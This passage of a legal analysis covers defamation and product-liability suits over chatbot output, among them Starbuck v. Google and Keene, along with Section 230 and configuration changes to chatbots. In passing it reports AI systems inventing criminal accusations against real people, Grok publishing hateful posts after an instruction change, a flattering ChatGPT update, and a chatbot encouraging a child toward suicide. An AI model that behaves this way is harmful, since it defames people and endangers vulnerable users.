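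Google told the court that Starbuck had misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was actually misled, according to Brittain (2025) at Reuters. A spokesperson also said that most of the allegations concerned Bard errors that Google had dealt with in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also presents the case as being about Bard's 2023 answers. The dates of the 22 outputs contradict both accounts, though Starbuck uses the Bard episode as evidence that Google had been warned.

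Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026, applying Delaware's very low pleading standard. In federal court, a plaintiff must allege facts that make his claim plausible, but in Delaware a complaint survives if recovery is "reasonably conceivable", which Adams describes as closer to possible than probable. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer) discusses how unusually permissive these rules are.

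The low standard explains how Adams treated the most publicized evidence, which came from the chatbot. To show that other people had seen the statements, Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not call its AI a habitual liar and then rely on its word. Adams thought it at least possible that the system tracked its users, had counted correctly and had not been manipulated into giving that answer. She therefore inferred that some of those users had seen the outputs he was suing over. Two people had also approached Starbuck in person after Google's AI gave them false information about him.

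Adams let Starbuck's allegation of actual malice proceed on the same reasoning. Starbuck said that Google's AI had produced an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before the parties had gathered evidence. If the chatbot could examine its own design and its output was accurate, Google would have acted deliberately.

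These supposed admissions are probably very weak evidence. A language model has no record of other people's conversations unless somebody connects it to one. It can sometimes repeat its system prompt accurately, but it has no direct access to the reasons for its own training. A user who keeps asking a chatbot why it lies about him also invites a dramatic confession. The law professor Eugene Volokh dismissed the admissions as red herrings in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the court's word "sensational" when describing the theory. A confession could still justify a request for the system prompts and design records, which would be far better evidence.

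The two letters to Google's legal department are more promising for Starbuck. Neither side gave the court copies, so Adams did not know which statements he had identified. She found it possible that the letters covered the 22 outputs, reached the people responsible for policing those outputs and led to no action. Starbuck must eventually show that those people, not just Google as a company, acted with actual malice. Adams would not assume that the lawyers were the wrong people to notify, since managing such a product is a team effort and few courts have considered the question.

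Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but Adams distinguished it for several reasons. Judge Cason had decided *Walters* after seeing evidence about the reader and the disclaimers. Starbuck's complaint didn't mention any disclaimer, and Adams refused to assume what warnings users had seen. Delaware does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, as long as a reader would understand it as defamatory. Walters had argued only that OpenAI knew its product could make mistakes, while Starbuck alleged deliberate design and specific warnings before the outputs appeared.

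Google also argued that Tennessee law applied, because Starbuck lives there, and that he had not properly alleged any damage. Adams found Starbuck's account of emotional distress, including his fear of an attack on his family, sufficient under either state's law.

Adams did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the purposes of the motion that it can. Google also did not rely on Section 230 in the motion. Starbuck still has to find real people who received the outputs, and his lawyer acknowledged that identifying the two people who approached him may be difficult. If most of the outputs appeared only on his own screen, he may have trouble proving that Google published them to anyone else.

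### Keene, Wolf River and the cases that ended early

In September 2026 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, allowed part of James Keene's suit against Google to proceed. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. He says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, included a statement in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence and a later one that he had murdered three women. Google argued that the summaries were not statements of fact, but Durkin found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

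Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint Keene filed on 14 October. He says he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that the company privately apologised for an unknown error. He alleges that an Overview said again in June 2026 that he was serving life without parole, and that others called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Keene denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin. According to Bot Mutiny, he is a limited public figure and must prove actual malice.

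The ruling may matter more than the Delaware one, because federal courts require a claim to be plausible, not just conceivable. Keene says other named people saw the same or similar results, which should help him prove publication. But his complaint is unclear about money, giving a figure of at least $2.5 million on the first page and later asking for what appears to be $250 million.

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $100 million. It says that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that Google moved the case to federal court, which sent it back to state court in January 2026. The return to state court does not indicate who should win. If the Minnesota courts treat Wolf River as a private plaintiff,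 they could rule on negligence with evidence of actual loss, which Walters did not have.

Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta ended without a ruling on such questions. According to Fortune, he learned in August 2024 that Meta's chatbot was linking him to the Capitol riot, when a Harley-Davidson dealership that disliked his campaign against diversity programmes posted a screenshot. He could therefore point to a recipient who was plainly willing to use the statement against him. Meta settled in August 2025, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias in AI.

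In Battle v. Microsoft, the search engine Bing combined information about two men with similar names. It described Jeffery Battle, who runs an aerospace education business, and then, after the word "however", gave the eighteen-year sentence of a man who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Each part may have been true of one of the men, but together they defamed Battle. A court sent the case to arbitration on 23 October 2024. Arbitration is normally private and requires an agreement, which people often make when they accept a service's terms. Someone whom a chatbot defames may therefore lose the chance to have a court decide his claim because he also uses the provider's products.

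### Do disclaimers protect the provider?

Providers want courts to read Walters as holding that a warning about mistakes defeats a defamation claim. In January 2026, Google told a federal judge in Illinois that, because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not think its AI Overviews conveyed facts (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). Crowell & Moring add the argument that users know that the technology is experimental and that they should verify its answers.

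There is a case for giving warnings some legal effect. A commentary on Walters from the think tank AEI argues that the outcome encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. A reader who sees a prominent warning beside a surprising accusation also has a reason to check it. But a newspaper could not escape liability by printing "some of our stories may be wrong" on every page. If a general disclaimer always protected chatbot companies, suits over hallucinations would be pointless, as Eric Goldman's blog notes.

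Walters does not require such a broad rule, because Judge Cason also relied on what Riehl knew about ChatGPT and the lawsuit. Later courts can treat a disclaimer as one factor in how a reasonable reader would understand a particular answer. The disclaimer's wording and placement on the screen would then matter, as would whether the answer cites a convincing source. Starbuck and Keene both allege that Google's answers attributed false claims to sources that did not support them or did not exist.

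A configuration change can also weaken a disclaimer without changing its text. Suppose a provider tells its chatbot to stop hedging and to answer "just like a human", a phrase from the instructions that xAI blamed in July 2025. The warning that answers may be wrong is still at the bottom of the page, but the answers now sound more certain. A plaintiff could argue that the provider undermined its own warning, and that people who see a screenshot or a reposted answer may not see the warning.

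A disclaimer can help either side on the question of fault. In Walters, OpenAI's warnings were part of the evidence that it took care, but they also show that it knew its chatbot made things up. That general knowledge did not amount to negligence or actual malice in the case. It does make a decision to remove a safeguard harder to defend.

### An instruction aimed at a person

The clearest case of actual malice would be an instruction containing a statement that its author knows is false. If an employee adds the words "say that this businessman went to prison for fraud", knowing that he did not, the argument about hallucinations fails because a person chose the falsehood in advance. The provider can then only argue that the employee was not acting for the company.

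Providers are more likely to write a vaguer instruction, such as to be critical of a political opponent. This would show hostility, which alone is not actual malice, and a chatbot can criticise someone harshly without saying anything false. To prove actual malice, the opponent would need evidence that the instruction's author expected false accusations or seriously doubted the chatbot's answers, and released the chatbot anyway. The hostility is still useful circumstantial evidence, because Adams lists a motive to defame among the facts that can support actual malice, along with fabrication and a refusal to acknowledge a known error.

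An instruction about sources could be stronger evidence of actual malice than one about tone. The Supreme Court held in *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989) that deliberately avoiding the truth can support a finding of actual malice, though failing to investigate cannot by itself. In February 2025 an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A provider that did the reverse, telling its chatbot to ignore every source that cleared a particular person of wrongdoing, would have difficulty arguing that it had merely failed to investigate.

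Starbuck alleges this kind of deliberate bias, but so far his direct evidence is what the chatbot said. If discovery produces a system prompt that singles him out, or messages in which engineers discuss him, the case will become much more serious for Google. Otherwise, his argument will depend mainly on the letters.

### An instruction that loosens accuracy safeguards

Most harmful edits will not be aimed at a particular person. A provider that wants fewer refusals or faster answers may delete an instruction to cite sources, switch off web search or relax a filter that catches accusations against named people. Such an edit can give a private plaintiff evidence that was missing in Walters of what a reasonable provider could do. He can point to the previous version, which the same company ran the day before, and doesn't have to argue that releasing any fallible chatbot is negligent.

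The plaintiff would still have to prove that the edit caused the false statement, since the old version sometimes invented accusations too. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rate of false accusations rises from 1 in 10,000 answers about named people to 4 in 10,000. About one in four of the edited version's accusations would have appeared anyway, so there is roughly a 75 per cent chance that the edit caused any given one. If the rate rises only to 1.5 in 10,000, the chance is about a third, and the plaintiff loses if he has no other evidence. In general, if the rate rises from *r*₀ to *r*₁, the share due to the edit is (*r*₁ − *r*₀)/*r*₁, which exceeds one half only if the edit more than doubles the rate. Rerunning the actual question on both versions would be better evidence, because the average may hide a large effect on questions about one person.

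Volokh's negligent-design proposal, from his 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*, would apply here. He suggested that a private plaintiff with proven losses could argue that the provider had unreasonably omitted a feasible safeguard, such as software that checks whether a quotation exists before the chatbot displays it. A similar check of citations might have caught ChatGPT's false accusation against Jonathan Turley. A provider that switched off such a check would be in a worse position than one that had never built it, because it could not easily claim that the check was impractical.

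Providers can reasonably object that a stricter filter also removes true statements about people who have committed crimes, which readers may need. They can also object that courts would have to decide which safeguards were standard and whether a newer one was worth adopting. Eric Goldman's blog warns that this would raise expensive factual disputes, and Volokh's proposal does not avoid that expense. The dispute is narrower when an edit removes an existing safeguard, because the parties can compare two known versions and ask what the provider gained from the change.

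The same edit helps a public figure less, because St. Amant requires actual doubt about the truth of a statement, and a provider that removes a safeguard without thinking about accuracy has only been careless. The case for recklessness is stronger if tests before release showed the chatbot inventing crimes about real people and managers released it anyway. The provider would answer that nobody doubted the particular sentence, because nobody had seen it. A plaintiff could compare the provider to a newspaper that prints whatever a known fabricator sends in, since St. Amant allows a jury to infer recklessness from obvious reasons to distrust a source. No American court has ruled on that comparison for a chatbot. Judge Cason's finding against actual malice rested on OpenAI's unchallenged efforts to reduce errors, and a provider that had just reversed such efforts could not make that defense.

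### Doing nothing after a complaint

The most practical way for a public figure to tie a false output to someone's state of mind is to notify the provider. Under Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal, a person tells the provider that its chatbot keeps making a particular false statement about them. If the provider could stop the statement but doesn't, the person can argue that it knowingly or recklessly published the later repetitions. The provider doesn't have to retrain its model, because separate software can check each reply before users see it. The Volokh Conspiracy's discussion of Starbuck's suit likewise treats ignored warnings as possible evidence of actual malice.

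The proposal works best for a falsehood that recurs. Starbuck's list contains the claim about the Capitol riot four times in two weeks, and he had already sued Meta over a similar one. If his letters to Google mentioned the claim and gave evidence that he was elsewhere, the later repetitions look hard to excuse. But a letter in August could not have mentioned the invented shooting that first appears on 17 October. Keene has the same difficulty with the statements about drugs and guns, though he says he complained about the life sentence more than a year earlier. Both men could argue that, after several inventions, the provider should have blocked any criminal accusation against them that lacked a real source. That argument is stronger for negligence than for actual malice.

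The timing of the outputs also matters. The first of the 22 outputs in Starbuck's case appeared two days after his second letter, which is little time for a legal department to investigate and engineers to respond. The last appeared 11 weeks after his first letter.

The main objection is that a complaint does not prove a statement false. People who committed fraud also write to publishers to deny it, and a federal appeals court held in *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977) that even vehement denials do not establish actual malice. A provider that fears lawsuits may block any statement that draws a complaint, even a true one. This objection is strong when the facts are disputed, but weak when a chatbot cites a nonexistent court case or newspaper article, because an employee can check within minutes whether the source exists.

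Blocking is also cruder than the proposal suggests. A chatbot can word the same accusation in countless ways, so a filter for one sentence will miss many others. A filter for a person's name protects that person from false accusations, but it also prevents the chatbot from mentioning their work or anyone who shares the name. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off its reply when asked about certain names, including Turley's and Brian Hood's. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose the scandal. A second model that checks replies about the person for the disputed accusation would be more precise, though it would also make mistakes.

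Once a provider has blocked a falsehood, later edits have to preserve the block. If an engineer deliberately removes it, knowing why it was there, the plaintiff has strong evidence of actual malice. If a code update removes it by accident, much as xAI says an update revived old instructions in July 2025, nobody has decided to publish the falsehood again. A private plaintiff could probably still prove negligence, since the provider knew the chatbot might repeat the falsehood and could have checked with a single question. A public figure would normally have to complain again, and the claim would depend on how long the provider took to restore the block.

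## Does Section 230 protect a provider for what its own model writes?

A person whom a chatbot has falsely called a criminal may be able to prove fault and loss and still face a defence under Section 230, which stops most suits that would hold an online service responsible for its users' posts. The law is unsettled on whether Section 230 also covers text written by the service's own model. The better view is that it usually does not, and several chatbot companies have not raised it in their early motions.

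### The statute and the Roommates.com test

In 1995 a New York court ruled against Prodigy, an online service whose users posted more than 60,000 messages a day. The court reasoned that deleting some offensive messages made Prodigy a publisher, responsible for any libels it had missed. CompuServe, which had no chance to review what it carried, had escaped liability in a similar case, so services had a reason not to moderate at all. The protection Congress enacted the next year began as a bill by Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, according to *Section 230* (2019), a summary by the digital rights group EFF.

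*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* bars courts from treating an online service or its user as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Because the protection covers only information from another provider, a service that helped to create or develop a post cannot rely on it, even if a user did most of the work.

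"Develop" could describe almost anything a website does, so courts had to narrow it. Roommates.com, a site for people renting out spare rooms, required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose their preferences from menus. When fair housing groups sued, Kozinski (2008) wrote for the Ninth Circuit in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* that a website develops unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Section 230 therefore did not protect the site's questions, the answers it required or a search system that filtered people by those answers. Under this test, an ordinary search engine does not develop unlawful content, because it may help someone find the material but does not contribute to what makes it unlawful.

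The site kept its protection for a box where subscribers could write whatever they liked. The court also explained when editing removes protection. An editor who corrects the spelling of a user's post is still protected, but if he deletes "not" from a sentence saying that somebody did not steal a painting, he has helped to create the libel.

Roommates.com lost the protection but still won the case four years later, when the Ninth Circuit held that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate.

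### The case against protection

A language model composes sentences that nobody has written before. For example, nobody else had supplied ChatGPT's false accusation against Jonathan Turley. Companies will probably answer that chatbots merely "remix" their training data, according to an article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. The article argues that this defense should fail if the plaintiff can show that the falsehood did not exist anywhere before the chatbot published it. It also cites Eugene Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has come across.

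Justice Neil Gorsuch seemed to share this view in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard Gonzalez v. Google, a suit over YouTube's recommendation of Islamic State videos. GZERO Media reports that he suggested Section 230 would not protect AI chatbots. He gave poetry and polemics as examples of what AI generates, and contrasted them with picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content. Those verbs come from the statute's description of the software that a protected service may use. Plaintiffs often cite the remark, but he made it while asking a question about recommendations, and the Court resolved the case without interpreting Section 230.

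*Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Brown's article for Reason magazine, reports that Cox, who wrote the law with Wyden, has said it does not protect the company behind a chatbot. Brown Political Review reports that both men opposed extending the law to chatbots in 2023. Judges give such statements little weight, because Congress voted on the law's text and the statements came 27 years later. They are still awkward for a provider that argues Congress intended the law to protect it.

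### The case for protection

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers at the firm Katten, argue that a generative tool should count as neutral because what it creates depends on the user's input and it works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. Jess Miers, then a lawyer for the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, made a related argument in 2023. She compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it responds to users' requests with material derived from other people's writing.

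The provider's best argument from the statutory text is that Congress expected protected services to use software that digests, reorganizes and translates content. A translation expresses someone else's ideas in entirely new words. But the list of software only helps to define which services can claim protection. A service can qualify and still be responsible for a particular text, as Roommates.com was.

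Older rulings on search engines also help providers. Colin O'Kroley sued Google because a snippet in its search results put the words "indecency with a child", from one court case, just before his name, from the next. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Google in 2016, although Google's software had created the false impression by the way it cut the text. A federal court in New Jersey had earlier protected autocomplete suggestions. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., protected search engines that had turned fraudulent locksmiths' false addresses into map pins.

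These cases let software select, shorten and rearrange other people's information, and even present it in a new form. But in each case someone else had supplied the underlying words or facts, and none involved a search engine that made up a criminal conviction.

Supporters of protection also fear that liability would limit useful services. Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, predicted in 2023 that courts would probably not protect ChatGPT and warned that companies would then restrict what their products could do. A provider might well block every question about a named person if each answer could bring a lawsuit, and a small company might not be able to afford lawyers.

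The fear is reasonable but easy to overstate, because a plaintiff who gets past Section 230 must still prove falsity, fault and usually damage. OpenAI won Walters without any ruling on Section 230. The practical reason to protect a host is that it cannot check what millions of strangers write. A chatbot provider cannot read every reply either, but it chooses the model, instructions and filters that produce them.

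### What courts had decided by late 2026

As of early December 2026, it appears that no American appeals court has decided whether Section 230 covers generated text, and that no court has ruled directly on a chatbot's answer. In August, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described the treatment of AI products that evaluate, transform or summarize content as an open question. The closest rulings concern Meta's advertising tools.

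The investors in Bouck v. Meta lost money on a nearly worthless Chinese stock after clicking on Facebook and Instagram ads, some of which impersonated well-known financiers. They alleged that the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that writes new versions of an advertiser's text. A Reuters reporter had tested the tool by asking for an ad about making 10 per cent a week. It produced several, including one that offered "steady weekly income with our proven system", a promise the reporter had not written.

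Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that all the offending content came from the scammers. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg rejected this in March 2026, writing that the scammers had inspired the language but it was "still the creation of Meta" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, highlights Seeborg's distinction between structuring what users supply, which the law protects, and creating the information itself.

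On the same day, Seeborg dismissed Suddeth v. Meta, a suit over the same kind of fraud. Those plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads, not that Meta had helped to write them. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) discusses the two decisions together. The cases are useful to compare because the main difference between them was who had composed the words.

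Bouck is still a limited precedent. Seeborg was deciding a motion to dismiss, so he assumed that Meta's tool had written some of the fraudulent text. His decision does not bind other judges, and Baran and colleagues think he should have ruled the other way. In June he dismissed the case anyway, reasoning that if Meta had helped write false statements that led people to buy shares, federal securities law barred the plaintiffs from suing under state law. Goldman notes that the plaintiffs' argument that Meta helped write the text defeated both its Section 230 defense and their own claims.

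A chatbot seems an easier case for a plaintiff than Meta's Advantage+ Creative. An advertiser chooses to run an ad and it appears under the advertiser's name, while Grok's replies appear under Grok's name without an outsider's approval. But the case may be harder when a chatbot repeats a falsehood that a user has just typed, since the Bouck plaintiffs alleged that Meta's tool added falsehoods itself.

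Seeborg also refused to let Meta plead ignorance on the grounds that software had reviewed the ads. Meta chose to use the software, he wrote, and a brief look would have shown that the ads were suspicious. Tushnet objects that Meta had no specific knowledge of the ads and that the ruling in effect lets general knowledge count. A public figure might try to extend Seeborg's reasoning to actual malice in a defamation case, but Tushnet's objection would be stronger there because Sullivan limits whose knowledge counts.

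Courts also disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendation algorithms. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), the Third Circuit allowed a suit over a dangerous "challenge" video that TikTok recommended to a child, because it treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) explains that the Fourth Circuit and a New York appeals court have protected such algorithms. If choosing a user's video can be a platform's own expression, composing a reply surely can. Those two courts protected the arrangement of other people's posts, so they could consistently refuse to protect a post that the platform's model wrote.

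Several defendants have not asked for a ruling on Section 230. Google left it out of its motion in Starbuck, and Character Technologies did not invoke it in Garcia, according to the website AI Standard of Care. Law360's coverage of OpenAI's motion in the Florida State University case mentions only other arguments. xAI could have argued that Section 230, which overrides inconsistent state laws, overrides Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, but AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only a First Amendment theory in xAI's challenge. An appeals court has temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

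The companies have not explained these choices. They may prefer to win on other grounds rather than risk a precedent against the whole industry. A company that calls a chatbot's output its own speech under the First Amendment also has trouble calling it "information provided by another" in the same filing. A company doesn't normally waive the defence by leaving it out of an early motion, so Google can still raise it.

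The next test may come from the sexualised images that Grok made. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes a suit by three Tennessee teenagers who say Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. A federal judge in California refused to pause a separate class action, brought by women, or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI has a somewhat better argument here than it would have over the "MechaHitler" posts, because users chose the photographs and asked for the changes, though Grok still made new images from them.

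### From quotation to free composition

Most chatbot replies mix other people's words with the model's, so a court may have to examine them sentence by sentence. Suppose an X user falsely posts that a schoolteacher went to prison for fraud. If the chatbot displays the post word for word under its author's name, the provider has a strong defence, because someone else made the accusation and the chatbot found it as a search engine would. A made-up quotation is different, because only the provider's system supplied the words.

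It is harder to say whether Section 230 protects a summary of users' posts. If three users have posted that a woman went to prison and the chatbot writes "three users say that she went to prison", it repeats their allegation in a new sentence. The provider can cite the O'Kroley decision and the statute's reference to digesting content, and it has a reasonable chance of winning. It loses that chance if one of the posts was a question, another said that a court had cleared her, and the chatbot reports that she was convicted, because this is the same kind of change as deleting "not" from a user's post.

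Battle v. Microsoft would have tested the area in between if it had not gone to arbitration. Microsoft could have compared Bing's merged account of two men to the snippet about O'Kroley. Battle could have replied that Google's software had only cut text, while Bing had added the word "however", which connected him to the other man's crime. According to the technology blog Techdirt, a Munich court took a similar view of Google's AI Overviews, calling them Google's own content under German law.

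In free composition, a user asks who the teacher is and the model invents the conviction. The provider has almost no argument for protection here, because it created the statement. A court would not need to ask whether it also materially contributed to it. If the user had asked the chatbot to make up a crime, he would share responsibility. But the statute's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in part" for creating the content, so the company would still be responsible too.

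### Is the instruction a material contribution?

A plaintiff does not need to rely on the system prompt when the model invented the falsehood. The prompt matters when the provider can say that the harmful part came from a user or a source. The plaintiff then has to connect the instruction to what makes the reply unlawful, because every instruction affects replies in some way. For example, an instruction to answer in fewer than 50 words does not contribute to what makes a reply libelous.

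An instruction about tone may be material to one claim and not to another. One example is the instruction that xAI blamed in July 2025, which told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. If a user in a hostile thread wants someone beaten up and the chatbot joins in with a threat, the menacing tone is a large part of what makes the reply unlawful. If the chatbot repeats the false report about the teacher, the tone matters much less, because the report is libelous even when worded politely. The tone would matter if copying the thread's confidence led the chatbot to drop the word "allegedly" or turn a user's question into a statement.

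Instructions about evidence are more closely connected to defamation. A provider that tells its chatbot to distrust news reports, or to stop hedging, affects whether the chatbot's statements are true. The provider is then fairly similar to Roommates.com, which also designed the process that produced the unlawful part of the content.

xAI could answer that its instruction was neutral. It applied to friendly threads as well as hateful ones, and users supplied the hatred. The Ninth Circuit has accepted similar arguments about features that recommend groups or send notifications, even when they helped users to commit crimes. Those features delivered what users had written, however. By xAI's own account, its instructions led Grok to publish further hateful posts. Crowell & Moring advise companies that want to keep the protection to avoid prompts and default settings that steer outputs according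 to their content. An instruction to match a hostile tone does exactly that.

xAI revived the instruction by accident, but that probably does not affect whether Section 230 protects it. The definition of an information content provider has no intent requirement, and text a company wrote is still its own when the company later runs it by mistake. The accident is more useful to xAI in arguing about negligence or actual malice.

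### Platforms that host their own chatbots, and users who repost

Grok's posts appear on X, which xAI bought in March 2025. If one company runs both the chatbot and the network, it can't treat the chatbot's post as information from "another" provider just because it appears beside users' posts. The company is still protected for the users' posts in the same thread. A court may find the company liable for Grok's reply but not for the user's post that prompted it, even if both contain the same accusation.

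The result is less certain if the chatbot and the network belong to separate companies in the same group. The network company would argue that it only hosts what its sister company's chatbot writes. Courts usually respect the separation between companies, so this defense might succeed if the network company had no part in writing the instructions or connecting the chatbot to its threads. A plaintiff would sue both companies and demand records showing who did that work.

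A similar dispute can arise when a business, such as a shop or a bank, builds a chatbot on another company's model. The business may argue that the model's developer supplied the words, and the developer may argue that they came from the business's prompt. A court can reject both defences, because both companies can be partly responsible.

Users who repost a chatbot's statement are in a much better position, because Section 230 protects a "user" as well as a service. In 2006 the California Supreme Court applied this protection to a woman who had reposted someone else's article in online discussion groups. Someone who reposts Grok's false claim about the teacher without changing it should get the same protection. If he adds "I know her, and it's true", he is responsible for that sentence. The protection covers only online publication, so a newspaper that prints the claim cannot use it.

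The teacher may thus have no claim against the people who spread the falsehood to most of its readers, which makes her claim against the provider more important. She could argue that her damages should include the harm from reposts, because any provider of a chatbot on a social network should expect them.

### A defence to liability, but not a right to avoid suit

Even a provider with a good Section 230 defence may have to wait years for an appeals court to accept it. Plaintiffs in a group of thousands of suits allege that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour and expose young people to harmful content. The trial judge let many of the claims continue despite Section 230, and Meta appealed immediately. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeals in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

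In the federal courts, each side normally gets one appeal, after the case has ended. A narrow exception allows an earlier appeal of a ruling that conclusively decides an important question separate from the merits, if an appeal after final judgment would come too late. Meta argued that Section 230 gave it a right not to face a trial at all, and an appeal after a trial could not restore such a right.

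Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, which an appeals court can still enforce by overturning the final judgment. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016. Congress uses explicit words when it grants immunity from suit, and it did not use them in Section 230. Some Ninth Circuit opinions had used the phrase "immunity from suit", but she found that none had decided whether Section 230 grants it.

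Trial judges can still dismiss a case under Section 230 at the start. If a judge refuses, the provider must usually exchange evidence, and perhaps go to trial, before it can appeal. It can ask to appeal early, but the trial judge has to agree, and Meta had already failed to get that agreement over an earlier ruling. In a chatbot case, the plaintiff would meanwhile get to see system prompts, edit logs and test results, and many providers would rather settle.

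Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that the decision makes early dismissal harder for services of every size. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the law's main benefit was always getting weak cases thrown out quickly. This is a real concern for a small forum when the judge in its case makes an obvious mistake. It is less persuasive for a company whose model wrote the disputed words, because that company may not be entitled to the defence.

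The ruling may also affect which chatbot case reaches an appeals court first. A provider that loses its motion must wait to appeal, but a plaintiff can appeal at once if the judge dismisses the whole suit. The first case about generated text to reach the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, may therefore be one that the provider won. Providers can still raise the Section 230 defence after a trial. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta has used it to challenge a verdict over social media addiction.

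### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the question faster than the courts. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed Section 230 protection against claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it without a recorded vote, but Ted Cruz objected, and a single senator's objection is enough to block that procedure (Fortune, 2025). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

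The bill covered any claim involving the "use" of generative AI, not only claims that a chatbot had defamed someone. It might therefore have exposed a platform to liability for a user's own post if the user had polished it with the platform's writing tool. A narrower bill could remove protection only for the words that the service's model had added, which is roughly the distinction Seeborg made in Bouck.

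In September 2025 Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over AI systems as defective products under federal law. That December Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham introduced a broader proposal, which would repeal Section 230 two years after the proposal became law. The delay is meant to force Congress and the technology companies to agree on a replacement. Repeal would change little for a provider whose model invented a crime, since the provider probably has no protection now. It would matter much more to X as the host of its users' posts.

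None of these bills had become law by late 2026. Any still pending expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce them without Durbin, who did not seek re-election. A narrow AI exclusion has support from both parties, so it has a reasonable chance of returning whichever party is in control. Full repeal looks less likely because its supporters disagree about what is wrong with the law. Many Democrats think platforms remove too little harmful material, while many Republicans think they remove too much. Either bill would normally need 60 Senate votes and the president's signature.

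A new law might not help people whom chatbots have already harmed. Courts presume that a statute does not create new liability for past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. Providers may also argue that Congress would not have considered excluding AI from Section 230 unless the section already protected it. But judges rarely draw conclusions from failed bills, and legislators often propose bills to clarify what they believe the law already means.

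## Can changed instructions make a chatbot a defective product?

Even if Section 230 does not protect it, a provider can defeat a negligence claim by showing that it took reasonable care, but reasonable care is no defence to strict product liability. Someone hurt after a configuration change would first have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product, a question American judges have only begun to consider. Showing that the instructions were defective may be easier, because the provider's previous instructions are evidence that an alternative was available.

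### How courts identify a defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's plan, as a cracked bottle does. It has a design defect if it follows the plan but the plan is too dangerous. A company may also be liable for leaving out a warning that would have made the product reasonably safe.

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, given the other designs the company could have used. Many states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, as the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on products recommends. California, where several of the largest chatbot companies are based, lets plaintiffs use either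 test. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Under the risk-utility test, a jury weighs much the same factors as in Learned Hand's formula for negligence, but it judges the product rather than the company's diligence. OpenAI's tests before its April 2025 update would help show that the company took care, but not that the flattering version of ChatGPT was a safe design.

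The consumer-expectation test has some appeal after a configuration change, because people who have used a chatbot for months expect it to keep behaving the same way, and an edit can change it overnight without their knowledge. But California's Supreme Court held in Soule v. General Motors (1994) that the test applies only where jurors can judge a product's safety from everyday experience. Jurors know from such experience that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a child to kill himself, but not how reliably a safeguard should work after 500 messages.

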